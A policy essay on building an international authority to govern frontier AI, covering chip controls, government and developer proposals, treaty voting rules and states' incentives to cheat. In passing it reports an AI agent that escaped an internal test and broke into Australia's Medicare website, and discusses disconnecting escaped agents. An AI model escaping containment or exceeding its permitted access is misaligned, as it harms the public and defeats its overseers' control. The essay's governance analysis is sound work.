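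Chip leverage may also weaken over time. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending on large amounts of computing power in large data centres, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Chips that a country has already bought also keep working after exports stop.

A newer proposal would change which chips are made instead of restricting who may buy them. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and make "inference-only" chips instead. These run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers explain that the plan relies on the near-monopolies in the chip supply chain. Suppliers wouldn't have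 to judge which countries deserved chips, but they would lose the freedom to make one of the most profitable products in the world. Someone would still have to monitor the training chips already in use.

### What governments have said

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister jointly launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to test models before release and have them independently evaluated, and asks governments to adopt common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

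This is a modest request, since the institution would have no stated power to license a developer, stop a training run or impose a fine. Governments could meet it with a certification body or something weaker.

The call launched with 22 signatories, made up of 21 leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries supported it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original list included the Netherlands and Germany, which matter to the chip supply, and several countries with large or growing data centre industries, such as Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were missing, as were Britain, France and India.

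Some of the absentees joined the remote meeting that President Macron called on November 9. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders of Japan and Britain attended, as did the US Treasury secretary. Participants agreed that an international framework was needed and promised to study a new mechanism for cooperation. Policymakers also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, which would help a country like C in the three-state case.

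The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position fits certification well but would be hard to reconcile with exclusive authority. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the companies' commitments lacked teeth.

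The US government has preferred voluntary commitments at home. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September, and officials met them again on December 3. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. President Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said the United States couldn't let China take the lead.

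The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the US government has given up nothing under it. The administration also blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models until October 11, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. It could just as easily cut off an international authority that depended on voluntary access to American models.

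China is building an organisation of its own. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Perfil later put the number at 38. Hosting it gives China influence over its agenda and staff, but doesn't give anyone else power over Chinese developers.

In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue, according to Axios. Trager considers the two countries' cooperation on safety weak and thinks mutual distrust overshadows the talks. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A dialogue can't provide that confidence unless it leads to some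 way for each side to check that the other is constrained.

The European position isn't entirely consistent either. Less than three weeks after the Commission's president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Shortly afterwards, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents, CNA reported. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an international stability board for technology, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

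The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for December 15, ahead of a Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The meeting was meant to build political support and wasn't a treaty negotiation.

### What the developers have asked for

Several developers want more regulation, but mostly from the US government. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* explains that a federal regulator could block releases and impose fines based on revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

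On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). The article argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology if both gave auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

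Each government would have to let outsiders see work that its intelligence agencies may also use. That would be a larger concession than the White House accord requires, since companies hire their own auditors under the accord. Developers might support this more readily than their governments would, because a company that slows down wants to know that its competitors have slowed down too.

### Starting without Washington or Beijing

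The AI100 project concluded that rules to remove AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). This is probably true of rules that slow development everywhere, but it's less true of an authority that collects incident reports, tests models and sets conditions for selling them.

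The states that might start such an authority currently exercise few powers that they could pool. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use the models. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

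Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these matters, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that evaluated models had the power to act on their findings. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as system capabilities, so regulators would often have to wait for harm before acting.

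Schwab and colleagues argue that these states can close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to ban. An authority could help by writing a model law. If twenty countries each adopted the same duty to submit AI models for evaluation, they could share one team of evaluators. They would be transferring a power they had just created, which should be politically easier than giving up an old one.

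The researcher Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that this would constrain developers. He argues that enforcement of the EU's AI Act against frontier companies is politically fragile, and that international agreements can't bind a US government determined to control AI development at home. He thinks middle powers should focus on how people and companies use AI. His argument about the US government is persuasive, but his alternative wouldn't have helped Australia, where nobody had chosen to use the agent that broke into the Medicare website.

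Controlling market access also gives members only limited influence over developers. A developer can give European regulators extensive safety documents, publish much less elsewhere, and sell the same model everywhere. Members would have more effect if they required changes to the model itself, because maintaining different versions of a frontier model is expensive.

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, and the United States and China are among the named countries that have signed but not ratified it. An AI treaty shouldn't let any single state block it from taking effect. It could take effect after, say, 25 ratifications, with more demanding duties that begin only once the main developer states join.

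The test ban's preparatory commission built a worldwide network of monitoring stations even though the treaty has not entered into force, and the stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. A group of willing states could similarly start an AI incident register and a joint testing laboratory before the United States and China joined an AI treaty.

If only one of the United States and China could join the authority at first, the United States would be the better choice. By the blueprint's shares of computing power, an authority with every state except China would cover about 85% of the world's capacity, compared with about 25% for one with every state except the United States. But China might see an American-led authority that excluded it as another attempt to contain it, and it already has its own organisation through which it could respond.

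### Building a developer instead

Abecassis, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest that middle powers build frontier models together. They argue that these states must otherwise either depend on foreign AI systems or become weaker by avoiding them. The partners could share the cost of training, and each could pay for its own use of the models.

The cost would be high. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading computer cluster could cost $20.6 billion. Five planned European "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 AI chips. Their combined computing power would be substantial, but less than half of what American companies already had in October 2025.

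Members of a successful partnership could bargain by offering to put their own developer under inspection if Washington and Beijing did the same. But they would also have a national industry to protect, so they might become less enthusiastic about giving an authority strong powers.

The plan has some weak points. The partnership would probably depend on American-designed chips, which the US government could withhold. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who emigrated to California years ago and may not want to return. Another developer trying to catch up with the leaders could also make the race harder to slow down. If the main aim is safety, a joint testing laboratory would be a much cheaper place to start.

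### Could the United States regulate alone?

Some analysts think Washington can safely slow its own developers without a treaty. ChinaTalk considers limiting the computing power or automation that American companies may use in research, and requiring them to test finished models for longer before release. It expects limits on research to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and release delays to preserve the lead or even increase it.

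Chinese companies learn a great deal by following American ones. They train on American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and hire the researchers who know those methods or read their work. Suppose this is worth six months of progress. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap between them might barely change.

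Limits on computing power might also cost less than they seem to, because each further step in capability takes several times more of it. As an illustration, suppose the compute behind the best models grows fivefold every year. A company that lost half of its compute would fall behind by:

log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Five months would use up most of the American lead of six or seven months if Chinese companies kept up the same pace. ChinaTalk argues that they probably wouldn't, since they would have less to copy. That conclusion depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which outsiders can only estimate.

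This is a good answer to the claim that any American regulation would hand the lead to China. But release delays wouldn't have prevented the Medicare break-in, because the agent escaped from an internal test. National regulation would also leave C with no right to see the evidence, and the next president could repeal it.

American regulation could still make an international authority more likely. *NRDC v. EPA* suggests that the authority's orders would need a federal statute to bind American companies anyway. If Congress had already required licences and outside testing, joining would mean sharing an existing system with the authority, and the United States would have less to give up.

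### How voting rules set the price

A state gives up less power if it can block the authority's decisions. The Baruch Plan met opposition partly because it denied the permanent members of the Security Council a veto over punishments. An AI treaty would face the same demand for a veto.

Suppose that every state joined and that the United States had 75% of the world's computing power, China 15%, the EU 5% and everyone else 5%. The voting rules would work out like this:

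| Rule for passing a decision | Can the United States block it alone? | Can China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for each permanent member of the Security Council | Yes | Yes |
| Two-thirds of members, one vote each | No | No |
| 80% of votes, weighted by computing power | Yes | No |
| 90% of votes, weighted by computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Two-thirds of members, who must also hold two-thirds of computing power | Yes | No |
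| Two-thirds of members, including a majority of states with leading developers | Yes | Yes |

Weighted voting can give a country a veto even if no clause mentions one. The United States can block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions because they need 85% of the votes and it holds about 16.5%. Weighting votes by computing power would also reward countries for building more data centres, which is an odd incentive for an authority meant to control the risks of frontier AI.

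Double majorities require a decision to pass two tests. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote on listed chemicals must also include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. Requiring a majority of each group protects both without giving any single country a veto, as long as the groups are large. If an AI authority's developer group had only two states, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

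The United States and China could each have a veto over new powers for the authority, since their legislatures would have to approve those anyway, but they shouldn't have one over individual orders. If the authority found a developer in either country testing hacking agents on an unsafe network, that country's vote shouldn't be enough to keep the tests running. Inspectors would issue the order to stop and judges would review it, without a vote by governments.

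Washington and Beijing would give up control over individual cases but keep control over what kinds of cases the authority could hear. This is still a large concession, and neither government has shown any sign of making it. They might accept it first for a narrow class of orders, such as disconnecting an escaped AI agent from the internet, because each would want the other's escaped agents disconnected too.

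### Why a member might still cheat

A government may sign the treaty and later find that breaking it pays. Suppose a secret training run would be worth $50 billion to a country, and getting caught would cost it $200 billion in lost trade. On money alone, cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below:

$50 billion ÷ $200 billion = 25%

The other members might be able to impose a cost of only $40 billion on a very large economy. That economy would then gain from cheating even if it were certain to be caught. Better inspections therefore deter small states more than large ones.

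A treaty requirement for an independent regulator would probably fail in China, because regulators there answer to the government and the Communist Party. Their enforcement can be intense one year and light the next. If the leadership decided that a laboratory was important to national security, they would have little chance of stopping it.

China's local governments could also weaken a treaty that Beijing sincerely supported, since they want the jobs, investment and prestige that AI companies bring. A laboratory with friends in the provincial government might report its training runs as smaller than they were, much as environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors in 2016 to get better readings. Beijing jailed several people and sent central inspection teams to the provinces, which made such tampering riskier.

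China's incentives could also change. As long as its developers need foreign chips, they could lose access to them if China breaks the treaty. Once they can buy enough good chips at home, they will have less to lose from a breach.

An agreement with China could still be useful. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese nuclear facilities even though China's nuclear regulators are part of the government. A treaty could rely on evidence that outsiders can check, such as chip registers and training logs, and on central inspectors whose careers don't depend on the province. It should require the regulator to be competent, rather than require a kind of independence that China's political system doesn't allow.

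The United States would be an unreliable member of the authority. It joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Other countries might reasonably hesitate to restrict their AI industries in return for an American promise that could last only until the next election.

American states can also obstruct a treaty. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans who hadn't been told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that neither the judgment nor his instruction bound Texas. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. An AI treaty would need a federal statute that clearly overrode state law. Otherwise, Texas could let a developer operate outside the treaty's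 rules.

Companies have a lot of influence over whether Congress would pass such a statute. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. The government also has a financial interest in chip sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, which complicates any plan that relies on Washington to withhold chips for safety.

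An American breach might be easier to notice than a Chinese one, because journalists, courts and former employees can expose it more safely in the United States. But the United States can also leave a treaty openly, and exposure doesn't deter a government willing to do that. Members could discourage withdrawal by delivering the benefits gradually, for instance by renewing access to each other's markets and testing laboratories every year.
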